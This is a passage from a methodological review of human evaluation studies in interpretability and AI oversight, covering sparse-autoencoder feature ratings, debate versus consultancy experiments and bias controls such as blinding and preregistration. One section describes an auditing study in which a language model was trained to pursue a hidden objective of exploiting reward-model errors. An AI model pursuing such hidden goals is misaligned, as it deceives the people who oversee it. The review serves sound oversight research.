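The choice of excerpts can make a feature or neuron seem more interpretable than it is. Many neurons seem to have a single meaning when the rater sees only the excerpts that activate them most, but show several meanings at lower activations. Blinding the rater would not solve this problem. To address it, Bricken and colleagues divided the activation range of each feature and neuron into 11 equal intervals and sampled excerpts from all of them.

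Blinding helps with the next step, when the rater decides whether a loose pattern is enough to call a feature meaningful. For example, "technical text" fits almost any set of excerpts from instruction manuals, and a rater may accept or reject that explanation depending on whether they hope the feature is meaningful or expect a muddle.

### Features against neurons, with one blinded author

Bricken and colleagues compared SAE features from a small language model with the model's own neurons. The only rater, Adam Jermyn, scored both without being told which was which. He was a co-author of the paper and had helped write the scoring rubric.

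Under the rubric, the rater first forms an interpretation and then scores it out of 14. Confidence in the interpretation earns up to 3 points, its fit with the most active tokens up to 5, its fit with the tokens the unit promotes up to 3, and its specificity up to 3. When some promoted tokens don't fit, the rater can give one point back if their effects are clearly separate from those of the tokens that do. Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

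Features and neurons may look different enough for an expert to tell them apart. The team expected neurons to respond to mixtures of unrelated things, so a muddled set of excerpts would suggest a neuron. Guessing from this isn't in itself a failure of blinding, because the guess is based on the quality being measured, but it can still distort the scores if the rater stops looking for a pattern after deciding the unit is a neuron. Frequency is a more troublesome clue because each SAE feature is active on only a very small share of tokens. Any display that showed how often a unit was active could have revealed its type, whether or not the unit made sense.

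Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of the model whose weights they had shuffled at random. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the team couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest. They could have mixed these features into the blinded set as placebo explanations, because the features came from an SAE but not from a model that had learned anything. High scores for them would have suggested that the rater was rewarding the look of an SAE feature. The team describes inspecting these features, but not scoring them blind.

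Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the features' median score of 12 and the neurons' 0. If the rater had scored every feature one point too high on each of the four main items, the corrected median would be 8, still far above the neurons. The claim that features are interpretable in absolute terms is less secure. The team described features as quite interpretable if they scored above 8, a threshold it called very subjective, and the same correction would put the median feature right at that threshold.

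Features also did better than neurons in automated tests. The AI model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, and a language model then used the explanation to judge whether the unit promoted particular tokens. Its judgements were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests still depended on the team's choice of model and excerpts, but not on ratings that Jermyn's hopes for the result could have influenced.

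Two other choices limit the conclusions the scores support. Only one person rated the features, so there is no way to measure how far a second rater would have agreed. The team also excluded 460 of the SAE's 4,096 features before sampling, 168 because they were never active and 292 because they were extremely rare and atypical. Almost none of the rare features were interpretable, so excluding them raises the SAE's scores a little, but they make up only 7% of the features that were ever active, too few to move the median far.

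### Two designs of SAE compared

Comparing a new SAE with an older SAE is a harder test than comparing it with neurons, because the two SAEs are much more alike. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly. The standard design computes both together, and its training makes it underestimate the strength.

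Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order and didn't see which SAE, layer or part of the model each one came from. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could find one and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was interpretable.

The analysis paired each gated feature with a standard one that the same rater had judged, from the same layer and part of the same model. This removes differences in strictness between raters. With "No" counted as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, the gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average across 171 pairs (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). A one-sided test of whether gated features are better gave a p-value of 0.060. A two-sided test, which also allows for their being worse, would give about 0.12.

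Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated features were at least comparable to standard ones, but couldn't say definitively that gated features were better. The interval supports both conclusions. It implies a standard error of about 0.08, so the study would have needed a true lead of about 0.2 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

The paper also reports that, because of a debugging problem, raters judged Gemma's attention features (64 of the 342 features) separately and so knew which part of the model these came from. This leak probably did little harm, since it didn't reveal the type of SAE, and each pair came from the same part of the model anyway.

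A clue to the type of SAE would have mattered more. Standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active features, which the gated design cuts off, so an expert might have recognised a gated feature from a chart of its activations. The team called the study double-blind, but its account of the method doesn't mention asking raters to guess which design each feature came from.

The paper is unusually clear about who did what. Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the new design but did not run the rating study, which János Kramár designed and analysed and Tom Lieberum carried out. As co-authors, Kramár and Lieberum still had a stake in the project. The raters seem to have been team members or people close to them, since the paper says "we rated" the features and the acknowledgements thank a colleague for help with labelling them.

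Several of the same researchers ran a similar blinded experiment later in 2024 with a newer design, the JumpReLU SAE. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, in random order, for a total of 405 ratings. The JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs received similar ratings. With 135 ratings per design, the margin of error on a difference between two designs is about 12 percentage points when half the features receive a given answer. A moderate advantage or disadvantage for the team's own design could therefore have gone undetected.

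### Two authors and no rival method

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how many of the features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) people can interpret. They applied SAEs to attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Two authors together examined 30 randomly chosen features from each SAE and agreed on a verdict for each feature. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, they judged 80% of the features interpretable on average, with a range from 60% to 97%.

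Every feature came from the team's own SAEs, so the raters always knew whose work they were judging. Any leniency raised the headline figure, because the study had no comparison in which equal leniency to both sides would cancel out. If the two authors accepted three features in every 30 that a stricter outsider would reject, the true average would be 70%.

Kissane and colleagues set themselves a fairly high standard. For example, they looked for a clear pattern in all 20 of the excerpts that activated a feature most, as well as in weaker ones. They warn that the method relies heavily on subjective judgment and expect errors in both directions. The two raters decided jointly, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed. The reported confidence intervals, such as 41% to 77% for the layer with 60%, account only for the random choice of 30 features.

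The team published the displays for 30 randomly sampled features from each layer of GPT-2 Small, so outsiders can also rate features from these SAEs. This makes the study much easier to check than one that releases only percentages.

### The blinded pilot of May 2026

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing people what a feature in a vision model responds to. Its method, EnergyDPS, steers an image generator directly towards pictures that activate the feature. The study compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which adjusts an image to activate the feature as strongly as possible, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt whose images activate it. For each of 100 features, raters saw four images from each method without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear that common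 element was from 1 to 4.

| Raters | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS | Lead over the better rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 | 0.76 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 | 0.52 |

The researchers' method clearly won with all three kinds of rater. Its lead among human raters was almost a third of the scale, and the AI raters had no reason to please the researchers.

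Raters may still have recognised MACO's images without labels, however. Zhou and colleagues note that methods like it often produce high-frequency artifacts, a fine, unnatural texture that a specialist would recognise at once. Raters would probably have found it harder to tell DiffExplainer from EnergyDPS, because both use image generators. EnergyDPS's lead of 0.97 over DiffExplainer is therefore better evidence than its similar lead over MACO.

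The scoring scale may also have favored EnergyDPS. Higher scores meant clearer shared concepts and "more visually informative images", and EnergyDPS is designed mainly to keep images close to natural photographs. A rater could give a natural-looking set a higher score without understanding the feature any better. The AI raters might have the same bias, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

The team also measured how much the raters' written descriptions varied. Descriptions of EnergyDPS images varied 5% less than those of DiffExplainer images and 14% less than those of MACO images. These differences are much smaller than those in the ratings. They also aren't independent of the ratings, because the calculation gives more weight to descriptions that came with a high score.

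Another limit is that the summary of the blinded ratings includes no result for the simplest approach, which is to show people the four real photographs that activate a feature most. The paper compares EnergyDPS with this approach elsewhere. People often find real photographs easy to interpret, so they might have been the strongest competitor.

### People who check an AI judge

In the other two studies from 2026, an AI judge does most of the scoring and people check whether the judge can be trusted. Blinding in these studies has a different purpose, to stop people from copying the judge's verdict.

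Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built DAFI, an AI agent that investigates SAE features and explains what activates each one, what it makes the model write, and how the two are connected. An AI judge scores the explanation of the connection from 1 to 5. To test the judge, two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the explanations of 40 features without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. One researcher agreed with the judge on whether an explanation was good enough for 38 of the 40 features, and the other for 37. Their ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.81 and 0.78.

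That is good evidence that the judge tracks expert opinion, although the team's sampling probably raised the correlations. The team deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores. The agent's final scores averaged 4 out of 5 across the larger set of features, so a random sample would have contained fewer poor explanations, and small differences between good explanations are harder to rank.

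Liu and colleagues used the 40 ratings to test the judge, so the ratings don't show that people prefer DAFI to other methods. A judge whose ratings match experts' ratings of one system's explanations could still rate another system's too high or too low. To test this, the two researchers would need to rate a shuffled mixture of explanations from DAFI and the other methods.

The human study in *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included two kinds of SAE, a standard one and the paper's own variant. Three annotators recruited from a university worked through 30 features. For each feature, an annotator read excerpts that activated it, wrote a one-sentence explanation, and predicted which of 15 new excerpts would also activate it. An AI judge's predictions matched the annotators' 97.3% of the time.

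This task has right answers, so it leaves less room for leniency than a rating does. But the team used the results only to validate the judge, then relied on the judge to compare the SAEs. In that comparison, their variant scored 0.924 and the standard SAE 0.921. People and the judge differed on 2.7% of predictions, far more than this gap of 0.3 percentage points, so their agreement wasn't close enough to establish which SAE was better. Jin and colleagues conclude only that their variant, which they designed to solve other problems, leaves interpretability about the same.

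The printed instructions call every feature a "neuron" and don't name either SAE. The account of the study doesn't mention whether the annotators knew there were two kinds.

### The coding sheet applied

In the tables, "no rival" means that people judged the output of only one method, and a dash means that the question was not coded. In the columns about authors and inventors, "done" marks a source of bias.

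| Study | Order randomised | Names hidden | Raters blind | Authors or colleagues took part | Inventors ran the test | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Not reported | Done | Done | Done | Done | Not reported |
| Kissane and colleagues, 2024 | No rival | No rival | Not done | Done | Done | Not reported |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024 | Done | Done | Done, one leak | Done | Not done (co-authors did) | Not reported |
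| JumpReLU experiment, 2024 | Done | Done | Done | – | Not done (co-authors did) | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | – | Done | Done | – | Done | – |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | No rival | No rival | Done, to the judge's scores | – | Done | – |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | Not reported | Done | Not reported | Not reported | Done | Not reported |

The tally for the seven studies is:

| Question | Done | Not done | Not reported | No rival or uncoded |
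|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order randomised | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Names hidden | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Raters blind | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Authors or colleagues took part | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Inventors ran the test | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preregistered | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Blinding is more common in these studies than audits in other fields might suggest. One reason is that feature ratings are easy to blind. Raters see every feature in the same display, whichever SAE it came from, so researchers only have to remove the label and shuffle the list. This doesn't work in a study that compares explanations written as sentences with highlighted words.

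Testing by people independent of the method's inventors is much rarer. In all seven studies, the people who ran the test had co-written the paper that presented the method, even when the inventor did not run the rating study.

### Predictions and decisions

Participants in prediction tasks have little opportunity to please the researcher, and these studies tend to use people with no connection to the project, such as online workers. Bias can therefore enter mainly through the choice of methods and tasks.

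Hase and Bansal (2020) compared five kinds of explanation, including their own method, which explains a decision by pointing to similar examples. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a decision, helped people predict a model's output on tables of data. Hase and Bansal's method helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. Users' ratings didn't predict which explanations were useful, so a clarity rating can fail to measure usefulness even when blinding has removed bias towards any method.

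Researchers who test other people's methods have less reason to want a particular method to win. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four existing ways of explaining image classifiers on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people trust the classifier even when it was wrong, and didn't help them enough to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An inventor who measured only trust could have reported the same explanations as a success.

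The choice of task can matter just as much. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) had 1,150 people use explanations to learn to predict the outputs of image classifiers. How much a given method helped varied widely between datasets. A team that tries several datasets and reports the best one could therefore present a real but unrepresentative benefit, as in the example of ClearPath's five filters.

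Making a test more realistic can reverse its result. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2024) revisited an earlier experiment on detecting fraud in online shopping. It removed simplifications that had made the experiment unlike the real job, then tested three popular explanation methods. It reached drastically different conclusions from the earlier study and found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful. Neither blinding nor random order would have revealed the problem, because the earlier task was too unlike the real job.

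At least one study of this kind, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had a preregistered main outcome. Pesenti and colleagues used another strong control, a fictitious classifier. Researchers can use one to study how people respond to explanations, but not to test whether a real method explains a real model.

### Blind auditing

Auditing is closer to what safety researchers want from interpretability. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams of researchers, who didn't know the hidden objective or how the model had been trained, then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training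 data.

"Blind" here means that the auditors didn't know which fault the model had. This control is essential because anyone who knows which fault to look for can find signs of it almost anywhere, including in a vague SAE feature. The auditors did know that they were taking part in an audit and which tools they had, so the study did not control for the possibility that they might persist longer with a tool that seemed promising.

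The three successful teams could inspect the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. Access may well have made the difference. But if access had no effect and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. That team may also have differed from the others in skill or experience.

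Even a perfect result from so few teams would be weak evidence that a tool helps. Suppose six teams are randomly assigned, three with access to the tool and three without, and only the three with access succeed. If access made no difference and three teams were going to succeed anyway, this split would still occur one time in 20. With four teams in each group, the chance of the same result is one in 70. The overall success rate is also uncertain, since three successes among four teams are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%.

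The result also doesn't show which tool was responsible for the teams' success, because the successful teams had several at once. In an unblinded follow-up, Marks and colleagues examined eight techniques separately. Knowing the answer let them study each technique in detail, but the follow-up couldn't show whether someone who didn't know the answer would have found it with that technique.

The audit is good evidence that skilled people can find a planted objective they know nothing about, but much weaker evidence that SAEs, or any other single technique, were responsible for their success.

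### Whether blinded studies report smaller advantages

If researchers' hopes inflate ratings, blinded studies should on average report smaller leads for the authors' method than unblinded ones. Four of the seven coded studies had people compare the authors' method with a rival and reported the result. All four were blinded, so there are no unblinded results to compare them with.

The four leads also varied widely in size. The difference in medians between features and neurons was 86% of the scale, and EnergyDPS's lead was 32%. Gated SAEs led by 6.5%, and JumpReLU SAEs had no clear lead. The most obvious explanation is that SAE features and neurons are very different things, whereas gated and JumpReLU SAEs refine a design that already worked. Teams can evidently still report a large advantage when a study is blinded, and some large advantages are real.

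Reviewers with a larger collection of papers would face the same difficulty. Suppose blinding reduces the authors' lead by 0.15 standard deviations, about the size of the allegiance effect in therapy trials, and leads otherwise vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.3. Reviewers would need about 63 blinded and 63 unblinded studies for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more if leads varied as much as these four do, and they would still have to rule out the possibility that careful teams both blind their raters and choose stronger rival methods.

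## What human studies of debate and oversight controlled for

In 2019, Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, and Amanda Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Debate can work only if human judges tend to find true arguments more persuasive than false ones, and human biases make this uncertain. Irving and Askell therefore argued that the field needed people who know how to run experiments on human judgment.

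The experiments below are selected examples. Their advantage over ratings of features is that the researchers know the right answer before a session begins, so they can't score a favoured method leniently. Bias can still enter through the choice of judges, what the judges know, when the sessions take place and what the researchers compare debate with.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used skilled human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems. Each question was about a long science-fiction story and had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The researchers ranked judges on a leaderboard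 by their average score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends at 90% scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong, so false confidence lowers the score sharply.

The team controlled for several things that could have exposed the dishonest debater or favored one side. They randomly assigned which answer each debater defended. Both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing the other's, so neither could frame the question first and the dishonest debater had to commit to a story unaided. After that, debater A always spoke before debater B, but random assignment made the honest debater equally likely to be A or B. The judge saw the latest speeches only after both debaters had submitted them, because dishonest debaters often took longer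 to write.

Participants couldn't see who else was in a session until they had filled in a feedback form, which asked them to guess who the others were. These guesses could have been used to test whether the blinding held, but the paper doesn't report them. The researchers did check that judges didn't already know the answers, and in 91% of debates the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%.

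Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). They reached verdicts after an average of 2.7 rounds in debates and 4.0 in consultancies. The average score in consultancies was −1.24, so judges would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping. When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two.

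### A baseline added months later

The team collected data between February and August 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and the group of debaters changed over those months. Some of the ten-point gap between protocols (the rules for who argues and how) could therefore be due to when the sessions took place and who was debating.

The direction of that bias is hard to guess. By June, the judges had months of practice at weighing arguments about stories, which should have helped them in consultancy, but little practice at questioning a lone consultant. When regular feedback sessions began, participants already knew human debates well, so most of the discussion was about consultancy and AI debaters. Some of the advice helped judges, such as asking the consultant to extend a particular quotation, and some helped consultants lie, such as replying that the story contained no evidence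 for the other answer.

The first of two checks in Appendix D of the paper tests whether the choice of story could explain the results. If some stories were much easier than others, verdicts on the same story would be more alike than verdicts in general. They mostly weren't. In human debates, the variance of correctness was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within stories. But there were fewer than three debates per story on average, so this check could easily miss a moderate difference between stories.

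The second check is a regression that allows for differences in skill between judges. It puts the typical judge at about 86% in human debate and 75% in human consultancy, almost the same gap as before, with p = 0.0487. This reasonably addresses the concern that better judges happened to work on the debates. The regression doesn't include the session date or the debaters' identities, and it treats a judge's skill in each protocol as constant, so it can't detect whether a judge improved between February and August. Comparing consultancies only with debates from the same months would have addressed the timing more directly, but with a smaller sample.

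The result was also close to the threshold for significance. The published figures imply about 130 correct verdicts in debates and 71 in consultancies. If judges had got one more debate wrong, the p-value of the simple comparison would have been about 0.06. The estimated advantage of debate would still have been ten points, but a small unmeasured bias would be enough to make the evidence for any advantage weak.

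### Authors among the judges and debaters

Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument. Everyone could serve as both debater and judge.

An author who hopes debate will win might give up early when judging a consultancy. Judges continued consultancies for longer than debates, which is some evidence against this. An author might also lie more cleverly as a consultant than in a debate, and the number of rounds can't show that. The paper doesn't give separate results for sessions without authors, although that would have been an easy check.

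Michael and colleagues also classified the judges' mistakes, a partly subjective task. They found that in 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a problem that better debaters could avoid. In 52% of the consultancies judges got wrong, the judge couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant, a problem that better liars would make worse. The researchers take this as a sign that debate will improve and consultancy will deteriorate as AI systems become more capable. The percentages represent about 11 debates and 13 consultancies, and the people who classified them knew which protocol each transcript came from. Blinding wasn't possible because a transcript shows how many people are arguing, but an outsider could have repeated the classification.

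The other evidence for this trend is that replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Neither change was statistically significant.

There is less reason to suspect these researchers of publishing only favourable results, because two of them, Samuel Bowman and Vishakh Padmakumar, had worked with Alicia Parrish on earlier experiments in which debate didn't significantly help. In those experiments, debaters had only one or two turns, and judges could skim the passage for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate did better in their study because it could always continue, and because judges could ask questions and saw only quotations from the story. All three changed at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

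Debate's inventors have also reported problems with it. In 2020, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors, and Beth Barnes described debates about physics in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument whose faulty step neither side could confidently identify. Michael and colleagues didn't find this to be a significant problem in their debates about stories.

The favourable studies share some authors. Bowman also co-authored a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, in which AI debaters helped human judges, and Julian Michael co-authored *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Carro and colleagues, who found a benefit in October 2026, share no authors with any of these studies, which makes their result more valuable as an independent test.

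### Which side comes first

If judges favour the last speaker, as in some experiments on persuasion, a fixed speaking order can distort a debate's result. Carro and colleagues prevented this by preparing every debate in two versions with the order of the arguments swapped, which gave 200 debates on 100 pairs of statements. The debaters also wrote each round simultaneously, because the team's earlier work had found that letting one debater reply to the other within a round favoured the second speaker. Khan and colleagues also swapped the order of arguments.

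The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had three rounds, and in each round debater A went first, debater B second and the judge last. This order is fair if debater A defended the truth about half the time. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the study of detective stories, fixed the order within each story, so the effect of order can't be separated from differences between the stories.

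### When the groups differ from the start

Carro and colleagues' main result is that 92 human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In consultancy, the accuracy of 80 judges fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The judges assessed statements about developments such as mirror molecules and exascale computers.

The debate group began almost ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve. Someone who guesses wrong and then guesses again has an even chance of being right, so a group that starts below 50% can improve without learning anything.

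The changed answers suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. After a debate, 19 judges changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If right and wrong judges had been equally likely to change their minds, about nine or ten of those 23 changes should have been for the worse. After consultancy, 16 judges changed for the better and 18 for the worse.

It is less clear how much better debate is than consultancy. The two groups' changes differ by 18.8 points, or about 2.1 standard errors, before any correction for multiple tests. Their final scores differ by only 8.9 points, or 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

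Besides the number of speakers, the groups' sessions also differed in interaction and pay. Judges questioned the consultant but only read the debates. Pay averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, because the researchers adjusted it as they learned how long the tasks took. Across their five experiments with people, they recruited about 690 participants and kept 507. They excluded people who failed an attention check after the debate or consultancy, or who finished too quickly. Where necessary, they also removed some at random to balance those with correct and incorrect beliefs about the general topic. If people were less attentive under one protocol, the check would have removed more of its weaker judges.

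The COVID-19 study has 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Judges averaged 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies each, which implies that about 51 people judged debates and 68 judged consultancies. If the 17 or so missing from the debates were less careful than the rest, the debates had slightly better judges. The similar starting scores suggest that the two groups differed little in knowledge, but they can't show whether the groups were equally patient.

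The benefit of debate also depended on what judges believed beforehand. Debate led consultancy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 but by 4.7 points among sceptics, a lead that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). A study that recruited only one of these groups would have produced a noticeably different estimate.

### What judges can and can't be kept from knowing

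Judges can always see whether they are judging a debate, with two speakers, or a consultancy, with one, and those who see both protocols may guess which one the researchers prefer. In Michael and colleagues' study, some of the researchers served as judges, and the judges agreed in discussions that consultancy felt considerably harder. Consultancy may be harder, but people who expect a task to go badly may also try less hard.

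Carro and colleagues reduced this risk by giving each judge only one protocol, but judges still saw on the screen that it was a debate and that Debater 1 would argue for Statement 1.

In two other experiments by the same researchers, judges read a debate, answered a question, and then discussed it in a chat room before answering again. Some talked to other people and some to two AI models, and the researchers didn't tell them which. This helps control for label effects, since people may discount an argument when they know a machine wrote it.

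One of the authors moderated the chats between people, using prepared neutral messages. A moderator who knows the answer could raise accuracy by steering the conversation, but accuracy did not improve. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

What judges are told about an AI's reliability is a different matter, because it is part of what the researchers are testing. Judges should treat an adviser's arguments differently if they believe it is usually right than if they believe it is right half the time. Two studies of people who believed the adviser was usually right are also the clearest examples of preregistration in this sample.

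### Two preregistered studies without an overall gain

*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple forms of help for people checking an AI's answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. The researchers chose questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would already know the answers.

In the first study, 192 online workers each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model's initial answer was right for exactly three of each person's questions. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, which amounts to a one-round debate. The others went straight to the chat. In a separate comparison, some participants knew they could earn a bonus if an AI imitating their questioning strategy became more accurate.

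Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after using the model, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its first answer. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who had not. The planned tests showed no significant overall benefit from the arguments or from knowing about the bonus.

An unplanned analysis was more encouraging. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others (p < 0.001). They had also moved less towards the model's answer in general. If this finding holds up, it is important, because an overseer is most useful when the AI is wrong. The preregistration shows that it was not among the eight original hypotheses, so a new study needs to confirm it.

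The first study was a limited test of oversight because participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. The second therefore gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question and pay of at least $840. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

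The guidance didn't help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others (p = 0.19). A rough confidence interval runs from three points worse to one point better, so this is fairly good evidence against a useful benefit from these lists. It is weaker evidence about guidance in general, because experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

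The instructions told all participants that some of them would see guidelines and asked them to take any guidelines seriously. That revealed the comparison and hinted at the hypothesis, but participants' wish to please the researchers evidently didn't produce a gain.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%, about the same as everyone else. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so the comparison is only rough.

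Preregistration also made visible where the studies departed from their plans. In the first study, the researchers loosened their recruitment rules after many people dropped out of a preliminary test, and simplified regressions that didn't work as planned. In the second study, they recruited in two waves as planned, but made unplanned changes to the pay and instructions between them. The guidelines appeared to do harm in the first wave (72% against 74%, p = 0.027) and made no significant difference in the second. Without the preregistered plan, the researchers might have reported only the wave with the more appealing result.

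### A different explanation of an earlier success

The same team also reanalysed a 2022 study in which Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a language model while answering difficult questions. People with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that questioning strategies, such as cross-examining the model, had helped participants find its weaknesses.

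On questions of factual knowledge, longer conversations tended to end in worse answers, the opposite of what might be expected if cross-examination explained the success. People typed an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong (p = 0.013). In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 (p < 0.001).

*Confirmation bias* proposes a simpler strategy that would fit this pattern. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, while the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 47.5%. Together, they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, which is higher than either scores alone, even though the person hasn't caught any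 of the model's mistakes. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

This is a serious alternative explanation, but the message counts don't prove it. People probably send more messages when a question is harder, and they get harder questions wrong more often whatever strategy they use. The explanation also can't account for Bowman and colleagues' results on questions about a long text, where people with the model also did best but the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. A new experiment could test the explanation by recording which answers people know beforehand and measuring the gain on the other questions.

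The reanalysis was possible because Bowman and colleagues shared their data, including records that weren't in the original paper. A team with no stake in the first explanation could then test a different explanation without recruiting new participants.

### The coding sheet applied to debate and oversight

The table uses the same six questions and notation as before. For blinding, "done" means judges didn't know the right answer. In the columns about authors and inventors, "done" again marks a source of bias. Nobody on these teams invented debate itself, so "done" appears in the inventors' column only where a team tested its own addition.

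| Study | Order randomised | Names hidden | Judges blind | Authors or colleagues took part | Inventors ran the test | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Done for speakers, not for protocols | Not done | Done | Done | Not done | Not reported |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025 | – | – | Done | Not done | Not done | – |
| *Confirmation bias*, study 1, 2025 | Done | Done | Done | Not done | Not done | Done |
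| *Confirmation bias*, study 2, 2025 | Done | Done | Done | Not done | Done | Done |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges, 2026 | Done | Not done | Done | Not done | Not done | – |
| Carro and colleagues, chats between people, 2026 | Done | Done for chat partners | Done | Done, as moderator | Done | – |
| Carro and colleagues, chats with AI, 2026 | Done | Done for chat partners | Done | Not done | Done | – |
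| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026 | Not done | – | – | – | – | – |

The tally for the eight experiments, which come from five papers, is:

| Question | Done | Not done | Not reported | Uncoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order randomised | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Names hidden | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Judges blind | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Authors or colleagues took part | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
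| Inventors ran the test | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Preregistered | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The easiest control is making sure judges don't know the answer, since a study of accuracy makes no sense without it. Several of the studies also tested whether judges already knew the answer by asking for a judgment before the arguments began. That check can't show whether judges guessed which protocol the researchers hoped would win.

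These studies rely more on outsiders than the interpretability experiments do. Most of the judges came from recruitment sites and had no connection with the researchers. Teams can use outside judges because reading a debate, unlike interpreting a feature, takes no technical training. Three of the eight experiments are by one team, so the tally doesn't reliably show how common each control is in the field.

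### Whether consultancy is a fair opponent

None of the six questions covers the choice of baseline, which may matter more to the apparent success of debate than anything in the table. In the usual form of consultancy, half the time the judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer. Following earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating this baseline shows little more than the benefit of hearing both sides. Psychotherapy researchers have the same dispute about therapies that outperform weak alternatives.

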